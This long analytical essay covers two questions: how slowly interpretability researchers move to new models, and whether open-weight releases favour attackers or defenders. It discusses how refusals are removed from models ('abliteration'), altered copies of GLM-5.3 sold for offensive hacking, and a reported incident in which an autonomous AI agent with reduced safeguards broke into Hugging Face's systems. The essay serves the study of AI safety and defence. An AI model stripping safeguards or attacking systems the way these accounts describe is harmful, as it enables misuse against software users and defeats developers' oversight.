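Researchers often take a year or more to move to new models after the tools exist. Interpretability papers from late 2026 still use models from 2024 and earlier, although Neuronpedia lists sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for newer ones, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3. It's hard to tell how common this is, because the last known count of the models that interpretability researchers study dates from 2024. Larger and more recent studies measure the age of models used in scientific papers, but they cover all of science rather than interpretability alone.

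### Which models interpretability researchers study

The 2024 count comes from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), by the team behind the nnsight library. They started with the 411 works cited in a survey of interpretability research. They dropped works that were from before 2019, had no experiments on a model, or used only closed, custom-made or non-transformer models, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they found the largest model studied and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%.

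In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, the largest model scored below 40%, even though much better open-weight models were available. In 2019 and 2020, the median model released to the public was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

The 184 papers all come from one survey's reference list, so they aren't a random sample. Some of the scores are estimates, because older models had often never been run on the test. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also built nnsight to make large models easier to study, so they had a reason to look for this gap. But their measure tends to make the gap look smaller, because it counts only the largest model in each paper. A paper that used a tiny model for most of its experiments and a big one for a single check would count as a study of the big one.

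Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2025 or 2026. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability has fallen behind what models can do, but this could happen even if researchers always studied the newest model. The best material for a new count is probably the public register that Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) published with *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. It covers 138 studies of SAEs up to October 2026 and has a field for the model each one used. Somebody would still have to add the release dates and check for missing entries.

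Individual papers suggest that SAE research goes to models that already have SAEs. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026) covers seven models, all with SAEs that others had already trained. They range from GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, to models from the Gemma 3 family, although SAEs for Gemma 4 had been available for months.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (June 2026) mainly uses Gemma 3 27B and Google's Gemma Scope 2 suite. The suite came out in December 2025, so at least one outside study was using it within about six months. By then the model was 15 months old and Gemma 4 had replaced it. The researchers chose them to test the models, SAEs and feature descriptions that people actually use. A suite that comes out late can therefore keep researchers using a model after its successor is out.

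Researchers who don't need ready-made SAEs can move to new models sooner, as Hsieh did with emotion vectors for Gemma 4. But many steering studies from 2026 still use Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5.

### How old the models are across science

Several larger studies measure how far published research lags behind new models, but they can't show how long interpretability researchers wait after a tool appears. They cover science in general, and all include closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Most also combine the time researchers took to do the work with the time journals took to publish it.

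The most recent study, *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026), examined 1,845 publications that compare language models with each other or with some standard. The median publication appeared online 474 days, or nearly 16 months, after the release of the newest identifiable model it included.

| Year of publication | Median age, all publications | Journal articles | Preprints | Age exceeded by the oldest tenth |
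|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 261 | 142 | 365 |
| 2024 | 482 days | 504 | 226 | 654 |
| 2025 | 557 days | 564 | 307 | 996 |
| 2026, to 28 November | 531 days | 569 | 228 | 1,295 |

The jump after 2023 is partly unavoidable, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and a paper from 2023 could hardly test a chatbot that was two years old. Gabashvili also changed how the papers were found, using existing reviews for the early years and new searches for the later ones. The levelling-off since 2025 looks more reliable, because it also appears among the papers from new searches alone. But the oldest tenth kept getting older, so many researchers are still publishing on models more than three years old.

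For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili could split the age at publication into two parts:

$$A_{\text{publication}} = A_{\text{receipt}} + D$$

Here $A_{\text{receipt}}$ is the model's age when the journal received the manuscript (median 299 days) and $D$ is the time from then until publication (median 137 days). Faster peer review would therefore remove less than half of the delay. The 299 days include the time before anyone started using the model, the research, the writing and any earlier rejections, and the dates don't show how much each contributed.

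The preprint column is the closest to interpretability, where much of the work appears as preprints. But it relies on only 17 to 49 preprints a year, and more than three-quarters of all the publications are about health. Medical researchers may need ethical approval or panels of doctors, which interpretability research on a model like Gemma does not require.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured ability instead of age. They identified 18,574 papers that test language models and scored the best model in each on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. They compared that score with the score of the best public model at the time of the test. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points. For scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later and larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap between tested models and the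 best public models grew by about four points a year.

This design tries to exclude publishing delay, but fewer than a fifth of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose better models, or most tests may happen earlier than assumed. Assuming a full year between testing and publication lowers the overall median to 3.83, so although the existence of a gap is well supported, its size is uncertain.

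The comparison also puts interpretability researchers at a disadvantage, because the best public model is usually closed. Even a researcher who always used the newest open-weight model would show a gap.

GPT-4o was the most common main model in papers from both 2025 and early 2026, although OpenAI had released it in May 2024. About 9% of the 2025 papers tested nothing better than GPT-3.5. But most of those papers named only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5 by default. About 2% of the 2025 papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3.

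The nearest thing to a published measure of adoption lag is in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026). Trišović followed 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them, separating papers that used a model in their research from papers that only mentioned it. Use typically rises, peaks and falls, so she fitted a curve to each model's yearly use $u$ at age $\tau$:

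$$u(\tau) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\tau + \beta_2\tau^2, \qquad \tau_{\text{peak}} = -\frac{\beta_1}{2\beta_2}$$

With each later release year, models took 27% less time to reach peak use. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, those from 2022 after two, and those from 2023 after a year and a half. Lifespan, the time a model's use stays above half of its peak, was also 23% shorter with each later release year.

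Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising. This can make recent models seem to peak quickly, because the slower ones haven't peaked yet and are excluded. The trend held when she required a longer period of observation, so it probably isn't only an artifact. Still, her data end in 2025, which makes the figure for 2023 models the least certain.

Model lifespans can shorten even as the models in Gabashvili's study get older, if most researchers move on quickly while a minority stays with very old models. That would also explain why the oldest tenth in the study kept ageing after the median age had levelled off.

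Scientists also used old models before chatbots existed. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues analysed 522,248 papers that cite foundation models, meaning large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks. The models that scientists used were on average 3.3 years old in linguistics and chemistry and 6.0 years old in physics. Most of this use involved vision models, so the ages are weak evidence about language models. The sizes are more relevant. Nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, compared with just over a quarter of the new models that developers built. Interpretability researchers are therefore not unusual among scientists in preferring small models.

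Publishing quickly can narrow the gap, as *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) illustrates. Iacono picked 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each study was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. He chose the studies for variety, so these medians don't describe research in general. Three of the preprints, which appeared on the same day in July 2026, used models between 455 and 722 days old, so some researchers use old models even when journal review isn't delaying publication.

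### The case for staying with an old model

The best reason to keep using an old model is that other people have already studied it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether SAE features make better text classifiers than ordinary activations. One study found an advantage, and another found that the advantage shrank against a stronger baseline. The baseline matters, but nobody can tell whether it explains the whole disagreement unless the studies also use the same model, data and classifier. If each new paper used the newest model, disagreements like this would be even harder to resolve.

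*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, includes GPT-2 Small and three newer models, all chosen partly because they are prominent in interpretability research. This choice lets researchers compare a new method with years of earlier results on the same model.

Older models also have the advantage of existing SAEs. A researcher who chooses Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 8B gets a complete set with known faults, while the SAEs that outsiders made for Gemma 4 were checked less. Early users may have to discover problems on their own, such as the failure of the Gemma 4 E4B SAEs on the instruction-tuned model.

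Old models also tend to be small. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 Small's roughly 117 million parameters take up about a quarter of a gigabyte, while Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes. A student with a laptop can run hundreds of experiments on GPT-2 Small and repeat each one with different random settings, which is a scientific advantage over one expensive run on a large model.

Moving to a new model takes work even when computing power is available. Trišović points out that researchers have to rebuild and recheck their methods after each move, and that this is hardest for poorly funded institutions. An archived open-weight model, by contrast, keeps working indefinitely. Gabashvili warns against judging research by how new its model is, because that could discourage people from repeating earlier work.

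### The case for moving

*MIB* notes that analyzing how a model performs a task is generally meaningful only if the model performs it well. GPT-2 Small cannot plan a cyberattack, work through a long mathematical proof or decide whether to obey an instruction hidden in an email, so researchers cannot use it to study how models do these things. Even on tasks it can do, its internal mechanisms may differ in kind from those of larger models trained on more data.

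Long reasoning is one difference between old and new models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) criticises the field for relying on small models and simple tasks, such as predicting a single next token, when real use involves generating many. GLM-5.3 can write more than 100,000 tokens before it finishes an answer. A probe that works on the last token of a short prompt may fail somewhere in an output that long, or raise too many false alarms to be usable. Testing on an older model that answers immediately would not reveal either problem.

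Tool use adds text that neither the user nor the model wrote, such as web pages, error messages and program output. A monitor developed on ordinary conversations may have had no exposure to similar text, so there is reason to test on models that can use tools. Some models with SAEs, such as gpt-oss-20b, already can.

Many new models are also mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896, according to Iacono. Researchers can still train an SAE on the activations between such a model's layers, as Goodfire did with Kimi K2 Thinking. Explaining how a layer produced those activations is harder, because two tokens may have gone through entirely different experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) notes that interpretability research has largely focused on dense models, which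 use all their parameters for every token. It presents evidence that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks, but says the field still has no unified account of what they do.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Researchers comparing two ways to train an SAE can reasonably use Gemma 2, since they test both methods on the same model, but anyone claiming that a probe detects deception in current AI systems needs to test it on those systems. Similarly, Iacono expects claims about ability to go out of date quickly, while findings about how a model fails may last longer even if the failure rate changes. He hasn't tested this distinction, but it seems more sensible than treating every result on an old model as obsolete.

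### Do the results hold on newer models?

Researchers rarely check whether their results hold on newer models. Only three of the 40 studies Iacono reviewed clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor model. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies they examined, so the gap they report measures how old the evidence is and can't tell us how often it is wrong.

Outside researchers rechecked Anthropic's 2026 interpretability finding about emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it held up only in part on the newer Gemma 4. Gemma 4 is also much smaller and comes from a different developer, so the difference in results may have nothing to do with its age.

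Other checks show that a result holds across models, but not that it holds on newer ones. AxBench compared steering with SAEs to steering with a simple difference between means. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a later test of this comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as old as the Gemma 2 models in AxBench. The task was to make the model answer in a chosen language. The difference between means scored 84.5 when computed from the model's ordinary activations and 42.3 when computed from SAE features. The two versions steered at different layers, so the SAE may not be the only cause of the gap.

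*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* has the same limitation, since it doesn't test Gemma 4. It tests whether automatic descriptions of SAE features still fit when a text changes language, script or wording. The main pattern in Gemma 3 27B also appeared in two smaller Gemma 3 models and in the older Llama 3.1 8B, which is good evidence that the pattern isn't specific to one model or one set of SAEs.

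At least one kind of tool clearly becomes less reliable as new models come out. Developers often train a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers, including for safety. In a 2025 study that Trišović cites, Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on the answers of existing models do poorly on the answers of newer ones. A laboratory that keeps its old judge could therefore misgrade a new model even if the test questions are still good.

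Iacono suggests rerunning a few representative cases, chosen because a change in them would change the conclusion, rather than repeating every study after every release, which would take far too much work. For a probe, that could mean using a few dozen labelled texts from the new model, about as many as Alpman and Altun needed to train a new probe.

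## Does the difference in speed favour attackers or defenders?

The difference in speed probably favours attackers in the first weeks after a release, especially those with little skill. But the advantage is smaller than the dates suggest. The latest open-weight models already help with many hacking tasks without modification, and a probe or steering vector wouldn't restrain an attacker even if it were ready on the first day. How long defenders have before open models catch up with closed ones, and how they use that time, probably matters more than how quickly anyone ports a tool.

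### The argument that attackers gain

The argument that the difference in speed favours attackers has four premises: people remove a model's refusals before defensive tools for it exist, one altered copy then serves everyone who wants it, nobody can recall the copies, and a probe or steering vector protects only those who choose to run it.

The dates support the first premise. An altered GLM-5.3 was on sale within three days of the weights' release, while Neuronpedia lists no GLM models at all. But a sparse autoencoder (SAE) released with the weights would have helped researchers understand the model and would not have affected the altered copy. The measures that might have limited misuse were Z.ai's own. Baptista and Chen reported that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The trained refusals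 come with the weights, but the screening and monitoring work only where Z.ai or another host runs them.

One altered copy can serve everyone who has the hardware to run it. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so hardly anybody can run it at home. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's findings, models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year. Somebody with an ordinary computer can wait for one of those or pay a service that hosts a large altered model. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that mass distribution of finished copies goes further. Ready-made copies therefore give the most help to attackers who lack the skill to remove the safeguards themselves.

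The premise that nobody can recall the copies is the hardest to dispute. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it can't control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights are public. An old copy becomes less dangerous only as defenders fix the flaws it can find.

The last premise holds for attackers who run their own copy, but it leaves out two groups. A company that hosts an open model can run a probe on every customer's conversations, whether or not the customers agree. A company whose AI agent reads emails from strangers also has good reason to monitor it for hijacking. Faster ports would help both. Since most people can only use the largest models through a host, the premise is weakest for some of the most capable models.

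### What removing refusals adds

Removing a model's refusals can add a lot to what an attacker can do, even though it gives the model no new knowledge, because a model that refuses dangerous requests is of little use to an attacker. People who defend altered models often argue that removing refusals adds no capability. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a refusal-removal tool called Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into an "answering machine".

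Removing a model's refusals helps attackers more if the original refuses often. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it. The testers got around this by asking again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An altered copy adds little for tasks like these, because attackers can use the original as soon as its weights are released. Removing refusals matters more for openly malicious requests, most of which GLM-5.2 refused in the US government's tests.

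Saxe emphasises privacy in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that criminal groups usually aren't held up by any single task, but that they could change much of how they work if they had a capable agent that no company could watch. An open-weight model gives them one even with its refusals intact. He therefore considers GLM-5.2 a greater emergency than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's more capable but restricted model.

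### Defenders use the same models

The best-known defensive use of an open-weight model followed an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the company's systems. To reconstruct the attack, the response team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands. Commercial models refused to process them, so the team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive data inside the company. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main driver of the attack.

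In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide on Hugging Face's site, Boudier (2026) takes this as a reason for every company's security team to have a self-hosted model ready. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It also recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial services, which makes its account more credible. But nobody ran a matched comparison, so the case doesn't show how often commercial models block such work or how quickly a provider could have made an exception. Hugging Face also doesn't say that the team needed an altered model, so the case is better evidence for open weights than for removing refusals.

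Altered models have legitimate uses too. Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Unaltered models presumably also refuse some requests from police analysts who handle criminal material. Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but this is hard to check. 10a Labs, for example, couldn't classify three-quarters of the applications it found as either legitimate or harmful. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

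The research behind refusal removal also helps defenders. A developer can remove a model's refusals before release to see what attackers will soon have, or use the same directions to strengthen refusals, as REINS does with SAE features for Qwen3.5. But attackers benefit sooner, because they can apply an automated tool to a finished model in minutes, whereas a developer who wants refusals that survive the tool may have to train the model differently from the start.

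### A model of who gets delayed

Commey tries to work out when withholding a model's weights does more good than harm. He compares four policies: keeping the model on a controlled service, giving it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with hardly any.

Whether attackers or defenders benefit depends on three groups. If a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for alternatives. They might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival's open model. Defenders can also look for alternatives, but many have less money and fewer options. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

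Commey assumes that each group $i$ finds a substitute at a constant average rate of $\lambda_i$ per year, so its average wait is $1/\lambda_i$ years. If the model would give the group a useful capability of $q_i$, releasing it adds

$$\Delta C_i = q_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

by time $t$. The exponential is the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders ($\lambda_S > \lambda_D$) and the model is equally useful to both, release adds more to the defenders, and withholding delays them more than the attackers.

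That alone doesn't make release the better policy, because the opportunistic attackers gain as well. Over a chosen period, withholding is better if

$$\phi_S\,\Delta C_S + \phi_O\,\Delta C_O + I > \phi_D\,\Delta C_D$$

Here $\phi_S$ and $\phi_O$ are the harm that sophisticated and opportunistic attackers do with each unit of capability, $\phi_D$ is the protection defenders get from each unit, and $I$ is the harm from being unable to recall the weights.

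The following example uses invented numbers. The period is one year, $q$ is 1 for every group, and $I$ is 1.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having none after a year | Harm or protection per unit | Effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 6 months | 0.14 | 12 | 1.6 harm |
| Opportunistic attackers | Never find one | 1.00 | 4 | 4.0 harm |
| Defenders | 2 years | 0.61 | 10 | 6.1 protection |

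The total harm is 1.6 + 4.0 + 1.0 = 6.6, compared with 6.1 of protection, so withholding is slightly better. Release helps defenders far more than it helps sophisticated attackers, but opportunistic attackers add enough harm to outweigh the protection.

Now suppose the developer releases the model with safeguards that deter 60% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' benefit by 10%. The harm falls to 1.6 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 4.2 and the protection to 5.5, so releasing the model is better than withholding it. This holds as long as the safeguards deter at least 29% of opportunistic misuse. If everyone switches to an altered copy, the harm returns to 6.6 and the protection to 6.1, and the developer should have withheld the model.

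How quickly refusals can be removed matters in this model because it determines how long the safeguards deter anyone. In an illustrative calculation, Commey assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse indefinitely. That seems too high for an open-weight model whose altered version is on sale within three days, unless many opportunistic attackers never hear of it or can't afford it. The safeguards may deter little hacking even before anyone alters the model.

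Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions in a more detailed version of the model. Releasing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders early access in 31.3%, keeping control in 18.3%, and releasing with hardly any safeguards in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose. Keeping control was best in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them.

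The level of opportunistic misuse had a particularly large effect. Control won in only 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for misuse and 38.2% in the highest. How fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes mattered less. Control won in 25.3% of cases when they were slowest and 12.9% when they were fastest.

Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and nobody has measured:

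1. how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute
2. how long it takes different defenders to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them
3. how long defenders take to turn access into tested, working protection
4. how many attackers only an easily available model would enable, and how much harm they would do
5. how much protection wider participation adds, and how cheaply each side turns capability into attack or protection
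6. how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive data can stay with the defender.

Availability lags don't provide any of these, because they show only when a tool exists, not who can use it or to what effect. The fourth quantity may be the most important to measure, because opportunistic misuse strongly affects the result.

### How long do defenders have?

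New hacking abilities have usually appeared first in closed models. AISI describes the time until open models catch up as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. In July 2026 it put this window at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier, on short hacking tasks, and Opus 4.5, released 7 months earlier, on simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the main simulated network, where it did worse than a model released 7 months before it that wasn't the best at the time. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open model, which is the right one to use when planning for attacks. The evidence that the gap has narrowed is harder to check because AISI hasn't published the 2025 results for individual models.

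The open models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

Whether 4 to 7 months is enough depends on how quickly defenders act. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender with early access has protection in place before attackers get the model:

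$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

In Commey's illustrative figures, defenders take just under five months on average to install protection, and sophisticated attackers take just over a year to find a substitute. If an equally capable open model arrives after four months, the defender has about a 50% chance of being ready. If it arrives after seven months, the chance is 63%. Even if no such model ever arrived, the chance would be only 72%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, but they show that the earlier arrival of open models could matter a great deal if protection takes months to install.

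AISI warned that its result didn't predict how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview brought in April 2026. GLM-5.3's weights came out four to five months after Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic treat GLM-5.3 as the kind of model they had been preparing for. It produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts.

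On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed by 6 to 7 months. This doesn't show that the gap had widened since July, because Epoch AI used a different combination of tests and a newer open model. The estimate suggests that Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3 lower than Anthropic did, since 6 to 7 months before the model's announcement in August is January or February, before Mythos Preview came out.

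Part of the explanation may be that GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. By Z.ai's own figures, on the model's Hugging Face page, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding known vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests exploitation, it scored 54.4% and Fable 5 scored 78.0%. So the gap can be zero for one skill and many months for another. In principle this pattern suits defenders, who need to find flaws but not to build finished attacks.

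Only defenders with access to the closed models can use the window, though, and they still have to fix the flaws they find. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In July, the White House announced a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to sort such findings and pass them to defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

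Sometimes the window is much shorter than any of these estimates. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public in the browser's code but hadn't yet reached users, so an attacker with GLM-5.3 could use them to find flaws that users' browsers still had. Once a capable open model exists, a longer lag between closed and open models wouldn't help here, but shipping fixes sooner after publishing them would.

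### Filtering the training data

If a model never learns something dangerous, removing its refusals can't expose that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without biology text that could be relevant to weapons.

They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. They then flagged any training document with at least two of these terms. The stricter version of the filter dropped all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main training text. A gentler version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

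The filtered models did poorly on multiple-choice questions about the removed subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted relearning the subject when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model's main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

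A filtered model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding a second safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text helped, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. This weakness is serious because current agents routinely search the web.

It's also unclear how well the result applies to larger models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the four-option biology questions correctly, and they didn't turn their models into chatbots or agents. A much larger model might work out some of what the filter had removed. A strict filter can also remove ordinary biology that medical researchers would want the model to know. Still, filtering is one of the few safeguards that are in place on the day of release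 and don't depend on the user's cooperation.

Filtering seems less promising against hacking, since a model needs many of the same programming skills to repair software and to attack it. Filtering the original training text also wouldn't have removed the practice at finding vulnerabilities that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 in later training. All the model's gains over GLM-5.2 came from that later training, and Z.ai says its hacking ability grew faster than expected. Z.ai's release page doesn't specify whether the company did the kind of filtering O'Brien and colleagues tested.

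### Safety training that is harder to remove

Developers can also teach safety throughout training instead of adding refusals at the end. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety taught this way survives refusal removal, using six versions of a small 1.7-billion-parameter model. The safety measures included filtering out unsafe text, rewriting it as educational or cautionary material, tagging harmful passages, and adding examples of refusals.

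Agnihotri and colleagues gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after removing its refusal direction. The version with all the measures held up best and still refused most of the harmful requests after the removal. The version with filtered and rewritten text, but no tags or refusal examples, refused more harmful requests than any other version before the removal and then lost many of those refusals. A developer who tested the versions only before the removal would have chosen one that was easy to break. The researchers therefore recommend using the attackers' method, refusal removal, to test models before release.

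They suggest that a model trained mainly to produce refusals may concentrate them in a single direction, which is easy to remove, while several kinds of safety training spread the signal more widely. That is plausible, but the test was mild. They applied one fixed alteration and no further training, whereas an attacker can try many settings and keep the best. Qwen3 lost no refusals, but this may reflect a weak alteration more than strong safeguards. Small differences between versions are also weak evidence, because each model was tested on 50 harmful requests.

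Unlike filtering, safety training of this kind can leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, so a better attack could still extract it. The realistic benefit is that attackers would remove the safeguards more slowly or less completely. Even a delay of a few weeks would help if defenders used it, but no one has yet shown such a delay on a large model.

### Staged release

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, during which it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

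Z.ai says that both the delay and the later release help defenders. It argues that small security teams and open-source developers need an "open shield", and that a few closed companies shouldn't control the best tools. It published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan others. Both are useful, especially to volunteers who maintain widely used software without a security budget.

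Critics object that the safeguards become hard to enforce once people can download the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models best at exploiting security flaws. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, although they accept that defenders can benefit too.

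The delay postponed the altered copies by two weeks, since nobody outside could alter weights they didn't have. But that left little time to put protection in place. At Commey's illustrative rates, a partner with early access would have had about a 9% chance of doing so before the weights came out. The true figure may be higher for well-prepared teams, because some urgent fixes take only days. Most users of the affected software had no early access.

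Other developers have waited very different lengths of time to publish weights. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, 264 days after announcing it, while Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days. Commey suggests basing the release date on results, such as tested patches and the number of systems they protect, instead of the calendar. That seems sensible, but a company would find it hard to keep to while its competitors are publishing similar models.

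### Hosting policy

Hugging Face could make altered models harder to find, but so far it has done this inconsistently. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader, Audnai, had labelled it "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that other altered models from the same account were still available in November, along with another uploader's GLM-5.3 derivative. Its makers describe it as built for offensive hacking and say they have tested it on producing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer his questions about why it had removed only one.

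Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. A general model without refusals doesn't clearly fall under that rule, because its maker may not have designed it for any particular purpose. If Hugging Face judges a model by how it is described, an uploader can avoid removal by choosing a blander name. It could instead look at how the model was made. Lin and colleagues' classifier, which used the links between models and datasets, identified uncensored models far more accurately than a keyword search did.

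Supporters of stricter hosting rules, such as Woodward, want the platform to reconsider what it distributes. Weidmann objects that removing a model's refusals doesn't show harmful intent, and a broad ban would also take away models that security researchers use. Taking models down also wouldn't affect copies people have already downloaded, or stop anyone from uploading them to another site.

But a hosting rule can be useful without stopping determined attackers. It would mainly affect people who want a finished copy and won't make their own, who are the same people default safeguards are meant to deter. Since three accounts made more than half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, rules for a few prolific uploaders could have a noticeable effect.

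There are also options short of removal. For example, users must already accept conditions before downloading another of Audnai's altered GLM-5.3 models. Andy Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". According to 何, he wants researchers to look for a middle way between models that the developer fully controls and models with almost no restrictions, so that people can adapt a model without removing all of its safeguards.
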